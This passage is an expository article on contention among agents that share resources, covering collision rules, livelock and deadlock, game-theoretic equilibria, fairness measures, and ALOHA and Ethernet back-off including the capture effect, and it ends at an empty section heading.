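# When simultaneous requests cancel each other: contention, starvation and deadlock among agents that share resources

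## Requests, collisions, starvation and deadlock: the basic ideas

Contention arises when several agents need a resource that only a few of them, often only one, can use at a time, such as a radio channel, a disk or a square of warehouse floor. Engineers have worked on it since at least the 1970s, when many stations in early data networks sent over one channel. Game theorists study much the same situation as a problem of choosing differently from everyone else.

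Suppose two programs share a link that carries one message per time slot, and the scheduler refuses both requests when they ask for the same slot. Both programs request slot 1, and the scheduler refuses them. Both then request slot 2, and it refuses them again. If the programs run the same code and nothing distinguishes them, the same thing will happen in every later slot. The link stays idle even though it works and either program alone could have sent its message in one slot.

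Here, a resource is anything that only a limited number of agents can use at a time. An agent is anything that requests a resource, such as a program, a radio, a robot or a person. *A Survey on Adversarial Contention Resolution* (Banicescu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lists memory, disk storage, data structures, and wired and wireless channels among the resources that computer processes compete for.

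Contention is the state in which more agents want a resource than can use it at once. A collision happens when two or more agents request the same resource at the same moment. For example, ten programs that use a link in a fixed rotation are in contention all day without ever colliding.

A system's collision rule is how it handles colliding requests. In nearly every case, the system refuses all the requests, picks one winner, or lets the colliding agents share. All three rules appear in the literature on multi-player bandits, which are models of several learners who repeatedly choose among options of unknown value. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes the standard model, in which players who pick the same option all get zero reward. It also describes variants in which colliding players get a reduced reward, and others in which only one of them gets the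 reward.

Under the refuse-all rule, simultaneous requests cancel each other. Nobody has to impose this rule, since on a broadcast channel it describes what happens when transmissions overlap. *Contention Resolution Against an Adversarial Scheduler* (Bender, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem so that if two or more players send in the same step, none of the messages gets through.

Under this rule, an agent succeeds only if it asks when the others do not. This is an anti-coordination problem, in which agents do best by choosing different actions. That is difficult for identical agents, as the two programs in the opening example show. They start in the same state and take the same action. The scheduler gives them the same answer, which puts them in the same state again, so by induction they act alike forever.

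The programs need something to make them act differently, such as chance, identity, order of arrival or a shared signal. This is called symmetry breaking. For example, if two programs each toss a coin and request the next slot only on heads, then half the time exactly one of them will request it. Back-off means staying away from the resource after a collision, either for a while or with some probability. It helps only if the agents do not all back off for the same length of time.

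### Four ways to fail

The mildest failure is waste. Suppose that over ten slots, both programs request the link in four, neither does in three, and only one does in the remaining three. The link carries three messages in ten slots, so its throughput, the number of successes divided by the number of slots, is 0.3. Bender and colleagues distinguish between loss from overuse, when agents collide, and loss from underuse, when the channel is silent. Reducing one tends to increase the other.

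Starvation means that one agent never gets the resource while others go on using it. Suppose program A requests every slot, while program B waits longer after each collision until it stops asking. A's messages then fill the link and throughput is close to 1, so a designer who watches only throughput will think the system is healthy even though B sends nothing. Oracle's Java tutorial uses the word a little more loosely, for a thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) that cannot gain *regular* access because "greedy" threads occupy the resource for long periods.

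In a livelock, the agents keep acting, but their actions keep blocking or undoing one another, so none of them makes progress. The opening example is a livelock. Oracle's tutorial gives another, in which Alphonse and Gaston meet in a corridor. Alphonse steps to his left to let Gaston pass, Gaston steps to his right to let Alphonse pass, and they are face to face again.

In a deadlock, each agent in a group waits for something that another member holds, so none can ever proceed. For example, program A holds the printer and waits for the scanner, while program B holds the scanner and waits for the printer.

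Livelock and deadlock look alike from outside because both produce zero output. Livelocked agents are still acting, so a small accident of timing can free them. For example, if Gaston hesitates for a second, Alphonse gets past. In a deadlock, every agent in the group has already stopped and is waiting, so no accident of timing among them will help, and somebody outside the group has to abort one of them or take a resource away.

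### The four conditions for deadlock

The standard analysis of deadlock, *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), concerns operating systems that run many tasks at once. In its first example, one task needs the disk before it can continue, while a second task controls the disk but is waiting for the first to finish updating a file. Neither task needs more resources than the machine has, and the deadlock comes entirely from the order in which the system granted the requests.

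They found that four conditions must hold together:

1. Exclusive use. Each task claims sole control of the resources it needs.
2. Holding while waiting. A task keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
3. No forced removal. Nothing can take a resource from a task before the task has finished with it.
4. Circular wait. There is a closed chain of tasks in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

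Coffman and colleagues illustrate the conditions for deadlock with cars as well as programs. Traffic flows one way around a square, and a car blocks each of the four corners. Each stretch of road has room for one car, a car cannot leave its stretch until the next is free, and no tow truck is coming. Each car is waiting for the one ahead of it, all the way around the square.

The fourth condition also gives a test for deadlock. In a diagram where each resource is a point, an arrow runs from one resource to another whenever some task holds the first and requests the second. If the other three conditions hold and there is only one copy of each resource, there is a deadlock exactly when the arrows form a closed loop. If there are several interchangeable copies of a resource, such as three identical disk drives, deadlock still requires a loop, but a loop doesn't always mean deadlock, because a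 task outside it may release a copy that lets a task in the loop proceed.

Since all four conditions are necessary, a designer can prevent deadlock by ruling out any one of them. Exclusive use is hard to eliminate everywhere, because two tasks cannot safely share a file while one is rewriting it. For the other three conditions, Coffman and colleagues report remedies from an engineer named Havender. Tasks can request everything they need at once and start only when they have it all, though this leaves resources unused for long periods. A task that is refused a resource can release what it holds and request the whole set again, which is convenient only for resources whose state is easy to save and restore. Or the designer can number the resources and require every task to request them in ascending order, so that tasks can never wait for each other in a circle.

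Under these conditions, programs can livelock indefinitely but not deadlock if cancellation leaves them holding nothing. The scheduler in the opening example has refused both programs, so neither holds one resource while waiting for another. They can't form a circle either, since each member of a circle must hold something that another wants. Deadlock requires partial holdings, which means that agents have obtained some of what they need and lack the rest.

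A cancellation rule gives no protection once agents need two resources each. Program A can obtain the printer when nobody else is asking for it, and program B can obtain the scanner in the same way. No collision has occurred, so the collision rule has never come into play. The deadlock forms at the next step, when each requests something that the other already holds. (The dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about people who each need two forks, has this structure.)

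Havender's second remedy can turn a deadlock into a livelock. Suppose A holds the printer and B holds the scanner. Each is refused the other's resource, releases its own and starts again. Both then obtain the same first resource as before and meet the same refusal. Won's *Common Concurrency Problems*, a set of lecture slides on operating systems, shows this pattern in six lines of code that take one lock, try for the second, and on failure release the first and return to the top. Two such programs can repeat this loop without making progress. Won's solution is again a form of back-off, with a random delay before each new attempt that makes the programs less likely to keep colliding.

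### Stable patterns of behaviour

So far the agents have followed fixed programs. If they choose their own actions, it also matters which patterns of behaviour would last. Game theory describes this situation by listing the actions available to each agent and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan for choosing an action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

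*Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) uses two drivers at a crossing as an example. Each cell lists driver 1's payoff first, then driver 2's.

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

"Driver 1 goes, driver 2 stops" is a Nash equilibrium, because driver 1 would lose a point by stopping and driver 2 would lose a hundred by going. The reverse pattern is also an equilibrium. Both patterns use the crossing well, but in each of them one driver never gets across. A stable pattern is therefore not necessarily a good one, since it can starve a driver.

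A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which each driver chooses at random with set probabilities. A driver is willing to randomise only if stopping and going give the same expected payoff; otherwise the driver would always choose the better one. Stopping always gives 0. If the other driver goes with probability $p$, going gives $(1-p) - 100p$, which equals 0 when $p = 1/101$. So each driver goes about once in a hundred occasions. Both stop 98 percent of the time, they crash about once in 10,000, and each has an expected payoff of 0, the same as if they never moved. This equilibrium treats the drivers alike but wastes nearly all of the crossing's capacity.

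The drivers need one to go and the other to stop, with each going half the time. Independent coin tosses cannot produce this, because if each driver goes half the time, both go in a quarter of all cases. A traffic light can, because it ties the two choices together. It needs no police officer to enforce it, since obeying is each driver's best choice as long as the other obeys. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green, so going would mean a crash, while a driver who sees green knows that the other sees red, so stopping would lose a point. Each driver now averages half a point.

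A pattern of this kind is a correlated equilibrium: agents condition their actions on a signal, and none gains by departing from what the signal recommends. In symbols, let $p(a)$ be the probability that the signal recommends the combination of actions $a$, and let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff. Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s own part of the recommendation and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's. Then for every agent, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

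$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

For the driver at a red light, this inequality is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 \ge \tfrac12 \cdot (-100)$, and at a green light it is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 \ge \tfrac12 \cdot 0$. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequalities, because it is the special case in which the agents' actions are independent.

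The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, though Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the name to a paper by Rosenthal from the same year. The traffic light alternates between Nash equilibria, but a signal can do more. In one of Aumann's examples, the best Nash equilibrium gives each of two players a payoff of 14/3, about 4.67, while a signal that reveals only part of the random draw to each player gives them 5 each. People also seem to follow such signals. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, a large majority of subjects followed a mediator's recommendations.

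None of these definitions explains how agents reach an equilibrium. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, ask how a designer can program identical agents so that each behaves differently. The crossing has two efficient Nash equilibria, but identical drivers with no light cannot tell which of them should stop.

### Measuring how even the use is

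Throughput does not reveal starvation, so studies of shared resources usually report a second number for fairness. A common choice is the Jain index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, proposed. If $N$ agents have used the resource $x_1, \dots, x_N$ times, the index is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2}.$$

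Suppose four agents share four slots. If one agent uses all of them, the uses are (4, 0, 0, 0) and $J = 4^2 / (4 \cdot 16) = 1/4$, which is the minimum, $1/N$. If each agent uses one, the uses are (1, 1, 1, 1) and $J = 4^2 / (4 \cdot 4) = 1$, the maximum. More generally, if $k$ of the $N$ agents share the resource equally and the rest get nothing, the index is $k/N$. Jain, Chiu and Hawe give the example of dividing 20 dollars among 100 people. The index is 0.10 if ten people get two dollars each, and 1 if everybody gets twenty cents.

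That reading makes the index easy to interpret, but a high value does not rule out starvation. If nine agents get equal shares and a tenth gets nothing, the index is still 0.9. The index also depends on the period of measurement. If A uses a hundred slots in a row and B uses the next hundred, the index is 1 over all two hundred slots but 1/2 over the first hundred.

The index also doesn't measure how much the agents got in total. Four agents with one success each score 1 whether that took four slots or four thousand, so the index means little without the throughput. In a pure livelock, the index is undefined because every $x_i$ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

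## Two agents and one resource under three collision rules

The crossing with two drivers is one case of a more general game in which two agents decide at the same moment whether to ask for a resource. An agent's payoff is 1 if it gets the resource, $-c$ if its request fails, and 0 if it doesn't ask. At the crossing, $c$ was 100. Inaltekin, Chiang and colleagues (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel*, take $c$ to be the power that a radio wastes on a failed packet.

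The collision rule changes only what happens when both ask:

| Collision rule | Each agent's expected payoff if both ask | The same with $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One random winner | $(1-c)/2$ | 0.25 |
| Equal sharing | $1/2$ | 0.5 |
| Cancellation | $-c$ | −0.5 |

With one random winner, an agent that asks gets 1 if the other stays out and expects $(1-c)/2$ if the other asks too. Both numbers are above 0 as long as $c$ is below 1, so asking is best whatever the other agent does. Equal sharing has the same result for any $c$, because no request fails. Under both rules the agents ask every time and the resource is always in use. (If $c$ is above 1, the random draw is a losing gamble, and an agent should then ask only if the other doesn't.)

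Under cancellation, an agent that asks gains 1 if the other stays out and loses $c$ if the other also asks, so its best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### The equilibria under cancellation

As at the crossing, there are two efficient but unfair equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In each, one agent always asks and the other always stays out.

The third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose the other agent asks with probability $p$. Asking then has an expected payoff of

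$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-c) = 1 - p(1+c).$$

As with the drivers, this must equal the payoff of 0 from staying out, so $p = 1/(1+c)$. Each agent asks with that probability and has an expected payoff of 0.

In their paper on anti-coordination, Cigler and Faltings give $1/(c+1)$ as the probability that an agent stays *quiet*. This must be a slip, because it would mean that agents ask more often as the penalty for a collision rises, and the drivers at the crossing would go 100 times out of 101. *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) correctly gives the same figure for the same game as the probability of accessing the resource. The two readings agree only at $c = 1$, where both give one half.

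When $c = 0.5$, each agent asks with probability 2/3. Exactly one asks in $2 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13 = 4/9$ of rounds, both ask in another 4/9, and neither asks in the remaining 1/9. Each agent wins in 2/9 of rounds and loses 0.5 in the 4/9 when both ask, so its gains and losses cancel on average.

The agents could do better by asking less often. If each asked with probability 1/3, one of them would still get the resource in 4/9 of rounds, but they would collide in only 1/9, and each would earn 1/6 per round. This is the best two agents can do if they use the same probability and ignore the past. It isn't an equilibrium, because an agent whose opponent asks with probability 1/3 can earn 1/2 per round by always asking. For any value of $c$, the equilibrium probability is twice the best shared probability.

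Changing the cost $c$ doesn't help the agents much either. In the mixed equilibrium, one of the agents gets the resource in a fraction $2c/(1+c)^2$ of rounds, which peaks at one half when $c = 1$ and falls towards zero as $c$ moves away from 1 in either direction. Each agent's expected payoff is 0 at every positive cost. Cigler and Faltings measure this loss with the price of anonymity, the total payoff of the best equilibrium divided by the total payoff of the symmetric one. Here those totals are 1 and 0, so the price of anonymity is infinite.

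The exact formula depends on which requests have a cost. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) assigns a cost to every transmission, including successful ones, and finds a mixed equilibrium in which each agent asks with probability one minus the cost. At a cost of 0.5, that probability is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

### When a failed request costs nothing

At $c = 0$ an agent that collides gets 0, the same as if it had stayed out. Asking is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than staying out and is better if the other agent might leave the resource free. If both agents follow this reasoning, both ask in every round and neither ever gets anything. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its own behaviour while the other's requests block the resource.

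In *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha*, Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012) prove the general version for a radio channel on which each of $n$ users picks a fixed probability of transmitting. If no other user always transmits, a user's throughput rises with its own probability of transmitting, so the user sets that probability to 1. If another user does always transmit, the user gets nothing whatever it picks. A set of choices is therefore an equilibrium if and only if at least one user always transmits. Since always transmitting is weakly dominant for every user, they expect "network collapse".

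Any positive cost removes this equilibrium, because an agent certain to be refused would save $c$ by staying out. But a very small cost barely changes the outcome. With $c = 0.01$, each agent in the mixed equilibrium asks 99 percent of the time, and one of them gets the resource in about 2 percent of rounds.

It also matters that the charge falls on failures. *Stochastic Loss Aversion for Random Medium Access* (2012) models users who pay in proportion to their throughput instead. When everyone transmits all the time, throughput is zero, so users pay nothing, and this remains a stable equilibrium in the model. The paper calls it a "deadlock", though in the terms used here it is a livelock.

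### The bully

If one agent always asks, the other does best to stay out, as long as $c$ is positive. An agent that knows this can keep asking until the other stops. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call this strategy Bully. In any two-player game, a Bully player works out the other player's best reply to each of its own actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff, given that reply.

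The Bully strategy was tested on chicken, a game in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Two players who both yield get 3 each, and two who both hold firm get 1 each. If only one holds firm, it gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. The opponents were Q-learners, programs that estimate the payoff of each action from experience and usually take the one with the highest estimate. The learners picked an action at random one time in ten. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged about 3.37, almost exactly what it would get if the learners yielded every time they weren't picking at random. Learners paired with each other averaged between about 2.4 and 2.9.

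Bully works only against an opponent that adapts. Two bullies never yield to each other, so each loses $c$ in every round. This is a risk for learning algorithms that account for how their actions affect what the opponent learns. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) recounts earlier findings that such algorithms can behave "arrogantly" in chicken, with catastrophic results when they play against copies of themselves.

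Cigler and Faltings suggest charging agents to use the resource, so that nobody can keep it for free. If the aim is to stop bullies, I'd add that agents have to be charged for successful attempts to get it.

A bully never collides once its rival has given way, so it pays nothing when failures are charged, and the charge only makes the rival give way sooner. In their paper on symmetric equilibria, Cigler and Faltings instead have agents pay for each success. Each extra turn is worth less to an agent than the one before, and the price is high enough that every agent wants only its own share of the turns.

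Other proposals don't change the price. *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (2018) has all colliding agents back off with the same constant probability, and adds a monitoring scheme under which an agent can gain very little by being stubborn. The victim can also punish the bully by continuing to request the resource. In each round, the bully then loses 1 + $c$ and the victim loses $c$. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues look for punishments that hurt the other player enough while harming the punisher as little as possible.

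### More agents and more resources

With $N$ agents and one resource, a request succeeds only if the other $N-1$ agents all stay out, which has probability $(1-p)^{N-1}$. Setting the expected payoff of asking to 0 fixes this probability at $c/(1+c)$, so

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

For $N = 5$ and $c = 0.5$, each agent asks with probability about 0.24. One agent gets the resource in about 40 percent of rounds, agents collide in about 35 percent, and no agent asks in about 25 percent.

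As Inaltekin and colleagues show, there are also $N$ equilibria in which one agent always asks and the rest never do, and one for every group of two or more agents that randomise while any others stay out. Five agents have 31 equilibria, and they all use the same strategy only in the one where all five randomise. As $N$ grows, the number of requests per round in that equilibrium approaches a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of many independent, individually unlikely events) with mean $-\ln(c/(1+c))$. At $c = 0.5$ the mean is about 1.1, and the share of rounds in which exactly one agent asks approaches 36.6 percent. No cost would raise this limit above $1/e$, or 36.8 percent.

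Adding resources doesn't remove the problem if agents pick among them blindly. Suppose $N$ agents each choose one of $N$ equally good resources at random. Under cancellation a resource does some good only if exactly one agent picks it, which has probability

$$N \cdot \frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} = \left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1}.$$

With one winner per resource, it is enough that at least one agent picks it, and the probability is $1-(1-1/N)^N$.

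| $N$ | Share in use, cancellation | Share in use, one winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 39% | 65% |
| Very large | 37% | 63% |

The limits are $1/e$ and $1-1/e$. The lower one is also the best throughput of ALOHA, an early scheme for sharing a radio channel. The higher one is the benchmark in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem. In *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007), each restaurant serves one customer a day and picks at random if several arrive. About 37 percent of the restaurants get no customers. Another 26 percent get several, and these would also go unused if simultaneous requests cancelled each other. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) points out that the most efficient solution is a dictator who assigns everybody a restaurant.

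### Why identical agents collide for ever

All the symmetric equilibria above rely on chance. Without it, identical agents under cancellation can never succeed, as with the two programs that kept requesting the same slot. The general proof is short.

Let $s_t$ be an agent's internal state at time $t$. Its program chooses an action $a_t = f(s_t)$, then updates the state to $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes. If two agents running the same program have equal states at time $t$, they take the same action. They then both observe a refusal or both observe a free resource, so their states are also equal at time $t+1$. Agents that start in the same state therefore always act alike, and every request one makes collides with the other's.

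Spare capacity does not prevent collisions. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays. There is a bay for each robot, but both go to the same one.

The proof fails under the one-winner rule because the winner and the loser observe different results, so a single collision is enough to distinguish them. Under the cancellation rule, both agents observe the same result, so any difference between them must come from chance, identity, order of arrival, a signal, or private observations such as each robot's own position.

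Identities help only if the agents that meet have different ones. Cigler and Faltings imagine a factory that makes millions of wireless sensors and programs half of them to transmit in odd slots and half in even slots. Two sensors picked at random will have the same programming about half the time, and will then collide in every slot they use. A public signal, such as the day of the week, also gives two agents no reason to act differently if it is all they have. It becomes useful once they have acquired different roles for different days by chance, which is how agents can learn a correlated equilibrium.

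The agents need to randomize only until they first act differently. After that their histories differ, so they can follow a fixed convention. Cigler and Faltings discuss two conventions that the economist Bhaskar proposed in 2000. Under the "bourgeois" convention, the first agent to get the resource keeps it forever. Under the "egalitarian" convention, the two agents alternate.

The choice of convention affects how often the agents ask for the resource at the start. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and a payoff loses 10 percent of its value for each round of delay. Under the bourgeois convention, the first winner gets a stream worth 10 and the loser gets nothing. Each agent then asks with probability 0.95 until one of them wins, and the expected losses from collisions cancel the expected gain from winning. Under the egalitarian convention, the winner's stream is worth about 5.3 and the loser's about 4.7,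 so an agent gains little by winning first. The same indifference condition now gives a probability of about 0.5, and each agent's expected payoff is about 4.3 out of a possible average of 5.

Language models give a rough empirical check on the symmetry argument. They usually choose their words partly at random, but copies of one model can still favour one option so strongly that they act almost deterministically. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies play one-round games without communicating. In anti-coordination games, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome and 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium. They would have done better by randomising at the equilibrium rate. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had strongly positive scores.

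In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of agents running the model Sol chose between options A and B. All 24 groups chose A unanimously. When each agent received a private random number, without instructions for using it, only 2 of 24 groups were unanimous. No agent with a number below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 agents with higher numbers did. Two other models received such numbers in a related test and did not spread out as much, so a private number helps only if the agents use it.

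### What a designer gains from cancellation, and what it costs

Cancellation is attractive in practice because nobody has to pick a winner. *Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Methods for Agent-Based Simulations on the GPU* (Yang, Andelfinger and colleagues, 2018) describes how much work it takes to pick one fairly when thousands of simulated agents move at once. The method must produce exactly one winner per conflict, without bias, and give the same result every time the simulation runs with the same random seed. Letting the earliest request win, as the traffic simulator MatSim does, makes the result depend on the order in which the processors happen to run. Ranking agents by their position on the grid makes the population drift towards the top left. An unbiased method needs either fresh random priorities in every cycle or a random draw from a list of all the interested agents.

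Cancellation also penalizes crowding, which can be useful. In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) study players who each choose one of several sites of different value. The group benefits from every site that at least one player visits, and the designer decides how much credit players get when several choose the same site. They prove that giving no credit at shared sites leads to the best coverage that any symmetric strategy can achieve. Every other rule in which credit depends on the number of visitors does worse for some set of site values.

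A second visitor to a site adds nothing for the group. Under cancellation it also earns nothing, so a player's expected reward matches what its visit is expected to add. Take two players and two sites, worth 1 and 0.3. If players share the credit, both go to the better site, since half of 1 is more than 0.3, and the group gets 1. Under cancellation, each goes to the better site with probability 0.77, and the expected value to the group is 1.07. Harsher penalties reduce this value. If colliding players also pay a fine of half the site's value, they visit the poorer site too often, and the expected value to the group falls to 1.03.

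This result holds only when a collision cancels the credit but leaves the resource intact. Food that two explorers both find has still been found, but two radio messages that collide are both lost. If collisions destroyed the value of the site in this example, the same equilibrium would yield only 0.46, less than half of what sharing yields.

The loss is greatest when agents outnumber resources. Leshem, Krishnamurthy and Boyarski (2024), in *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, note that if collisions yield no reward, some agents must then get nothing in every round. They study equal sharing instead, for example by letting the agents on a server take turns.

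A designer who keeps cancellation has to discourage selfish agents from asking too often. Canzian and colleagues compare two ways to do this on a radio channel. The designer can charge users according to how often they transmit, or install a device that interferes with the transmissions of users who exceed their allowance. If the device can measure everyone's behaviour perfectly, the threat of interference achieves the best possible total welfare, while charging falls short because the payments reduce welfare. If the measurements are noisy and everybody knows it, interference works better for small numbers of users and charging for large ones. Both schemes need equipment that monitors every user, so they lose some of the simplicity that makes cancellation attractive.

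## Shared radio channels and random retries

In 1968 the University of Hawaii began a research program on linking computers by radio. Many terminals had to share one channel to the central computer. Because people at terminals send short bursts with long silences between them, reserving a slice of the channel for each terminal would have left most of it idle. In *The ALOHA System*, Abramson (1970) described a simpler scheme in which a terminal transmits whenever it has something to send. The central computer acknowledges every packet that arrives without errors, and a terminal that receives no acknowledgement sends the packet again.

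A packet carried 80 characters and took up the channel for about 34 milliseconds. Abramson assumed that if two packets overlap at all, the computer can read neither. He called this pessimistic, and a much stronger signal can survive an overlap, but signals of similar strength do make each other unreadable. He added in a footnote that two terminals whose packets collide must wait for different lengths of time before they retry, or their packets will keep colliding.

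### How much traffic gets through

Let $G$ be the average number of packets, including repeats, that the terminals start in the time it takes to send one packet. Suppose one packet starts at time 0. It collides with any packet that started up to one packet time earlier, because that one is still on the air, and with any that starts before it ends. To get through, it needs a window of two packet times in which no other packet starts. Such a window contains $2G$ starts on average. If the starts are random and independent, the chance of there being none is $e^{-2G}$, so the throughput is

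$$S = G e^{-2G}.$$

This peaks at $G = 1/2$, where $S = 1/(2e)$, or about 18 percent of the channel's capacity. Abramson assumed that each active user sends one packet every 30 seconds, and calculated that the system could support about 160 users at once.

The engineer Lawrence Roberts later doubled the maximum by dividing time into slots one packet long, a change Bonaventure describes in a textbook on computer networking. Terminals follow a shared clock and start transmitting only at the beginning of a slot, so a packet collides only with others in its own slot. The window shrinks to one packet time, and the throughput becomes $S = Ge^{-G}$. It peaks at $G = 1$, where $S = 1/e$, or about 37 percent. Large groups of agents in the one-resource game had the same upper limit.

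| Packets sent per packet time ($G$) | Throughput without slots | Throughput with slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 15% |

Past the peak, adding traffic lowers throughput, because an extra packet destroys more packets than it delivers on average. Without slots, the extra packet gets through with probability $e^{-2G}$. It also overlaps $2G$ other packets on average, each of which would otherwise have got through with the same probability. The gain and the loss are equal at $G = 1/2$, and beyond that the loss is larger. With slots, the extra packet overlaps only $G$ others on average, so the gain and the loss are equal at $G = 1$.

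The terminals don't control the traffic $G$ directly, because every collision causes repeats. Suppose new packets arrive at a rate of 0.15 per packet time on a channel without slots. Deliveries match arrivals at two levels of traffic, $G \approx 0.25$ and $G \approx 0.89$. Between these levels, the channel delivers packets faster than they arrive, so the backlog shrinks and traffic falls back towards 0.25. Above 0.89, packets arrive faster than the channel delivers them, so the backlog grows, more terminals retry, and $G$ rises further. A chance burst of traffic can push a working channel into a livelock, in which all the terminals keep transmitting but almost nothing is delivered. Abramson reports that two simulations agreed closely with his formula up to a throughput of 0.15, and that the system tended to become unstable above it.

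### Ethernet and exponential back-off

Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, applied ALOHA's idea of collision and retransmission to computers on a shared cable. An Ethernet station listens before sending and waits while another packet is passing. Collisions happen only if two stations start within the time a signal takes to travel along the cable. This usually happens just after a packet ends, when all the stations that were waiting start together.

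A station also compares what it hears on the cable with what it is sending. If the two differ, it stops sending and briefly jams the cable so that every station involved detects the collision. An Ethernet collision wastes only a small fraction of a packet time, whereas ALOHA stations send colliding packets in full.

Stations still need a rule for retrying. With $Q$ stations contending, each should transmit with probability $1/Q$, which gives the optimal average of one attempt per slot. But no station knows $Q$. Mogul (2019) describes the solution, binary exponential back-off, as a way for stations to estimate the number of contenders from their own collisions. Hayes and Molle (1995), in *Solving Capture in Switched Two-Node Ethernets by Changing Only One Node*, set out the standard procedure:

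1. For a new packet, set a collision counter to 0.
2. Wait for silence, then transmit. If the packet gets through, go back to step 1 for the next one.
3. After a collision, add 1 to the counter. If it has reached 16, give up on this packet.
4. Otherwise, pick a random whole number from 0 to $2^k - 1$, where $k$ is the counter or 10, whichever is smaller. Wait for that many slots and return to step 2.

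A slot here is the time it takes to send 512 bits, or about 51 microseconds on a cable that carries 10 megabits per second.

Suppose stations A and B each have a long queue of packets and both transmit at time 0. They collide, and both counters go to 1. Each picks a delay of 0 or 1 slots. If both pick 1, they collide again and the counters go to 2. Each then picks a delay from 0 to 3 slots. Suppose A picks 2 and B picks 0, so B transmits at once. When A's delay ends, it detects B's packet and waits for it to finish.

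The first collision is certain in this example. The chance of a second is 1/2, of a third 1/8 and of a fourth 1/64, because each collision doubles the range of delays. On average the stations collide about 1.6 times before one of them gets through.

### The capture effect

B has now sent its packet, so it resets its counter to 0. A's counter is still 2. Both start transmitting as soon as B's first packet ends, and they collide again. B's counter goes to 1 and A's to 3, so B picks a delay from 0 to 1 while A picks one from 0 to 7. B goes first with probability 13/16 and A with probability 1/16, and in the remaining 2/16 of cases they collide again. B is 13 times as likely as A to go first, although both stations run the same program and have packets waiting.

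If B wins, A's disadvantage grows. At the next collision, B's counter goes from 0 to 1 again, while A's goes from 3 to 4, making B 29 times as likely as A to win. Engineers call this the capture effect. *A New Binary Logarithmic Arbitration Method for Ethernet* (Molle, 1994) traces it to only the winner resetting its counter. After repeated collisions with one busy rival, the loser backs off as if many stations were competing, which is much too long.

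Hayes and Molle measured the effect in simulations of a two-station Ethernet with 256-byte packets. When the stations together sent 9 megabits per second, a station that gained control of the cable sent 214 packets in a row on average. The standard deviation was 363, so some runs were much longer. The first packet in the other station's queue waited about 47 milliseconds on average, and waits of several tenths of a second were not uncommon.

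The loser does get its turn eventually, so this is not strictly starvation as defined earlier. The winner may empty its queue, or the loser may fail 16 times, discard its packet and start the next one with a counter of 0, which gives it a good chance of capturing the cable. Over a long period the two stations get equal shares, so a Jain index measured over that period would hide the problem, as would average delays. Hayes and Molle point out that a well-known set of Ethernet measurements missed it because the experimenters averaged the one long wait in each run with the negligible waits of the packets behind it.

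Capture also makes the network more efficient, since the stations compete once per run instead of once per packet. Molle estimates that a busy Ethernet carrying only the shortest packets uses 37 percent of its capacity if stations compete for every packet, 70 percent with runs of four packets, and 90 percent with runs of sixteen.

For a two-station network, Hayes and Molle propose a fix that changes only one station. The modified station keeps its own copy of the other's collision counter. During its turn, it always retries with a delay of 0, like the bully in the previous section. When the other station's counter reaches a set limit, the modified station stops sending for an equal amount of time to give the other a turn. This lowered the maximum throughput from about 7 megabits per second to 5 with the shortest packets, but made almost no difference with the longest.

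Wireless networks also have this problem. *An Analysis of Short-Term Fairness in Wireless Media Access Protocols* (Koksal, Kassab and Balakrishnan) reports experiments on a wireless local network in which some traffic starved. Its analysis shows that exponential back-off reduces collisions but is unfair over short periods, even with few stations.

### Is back-off stable?

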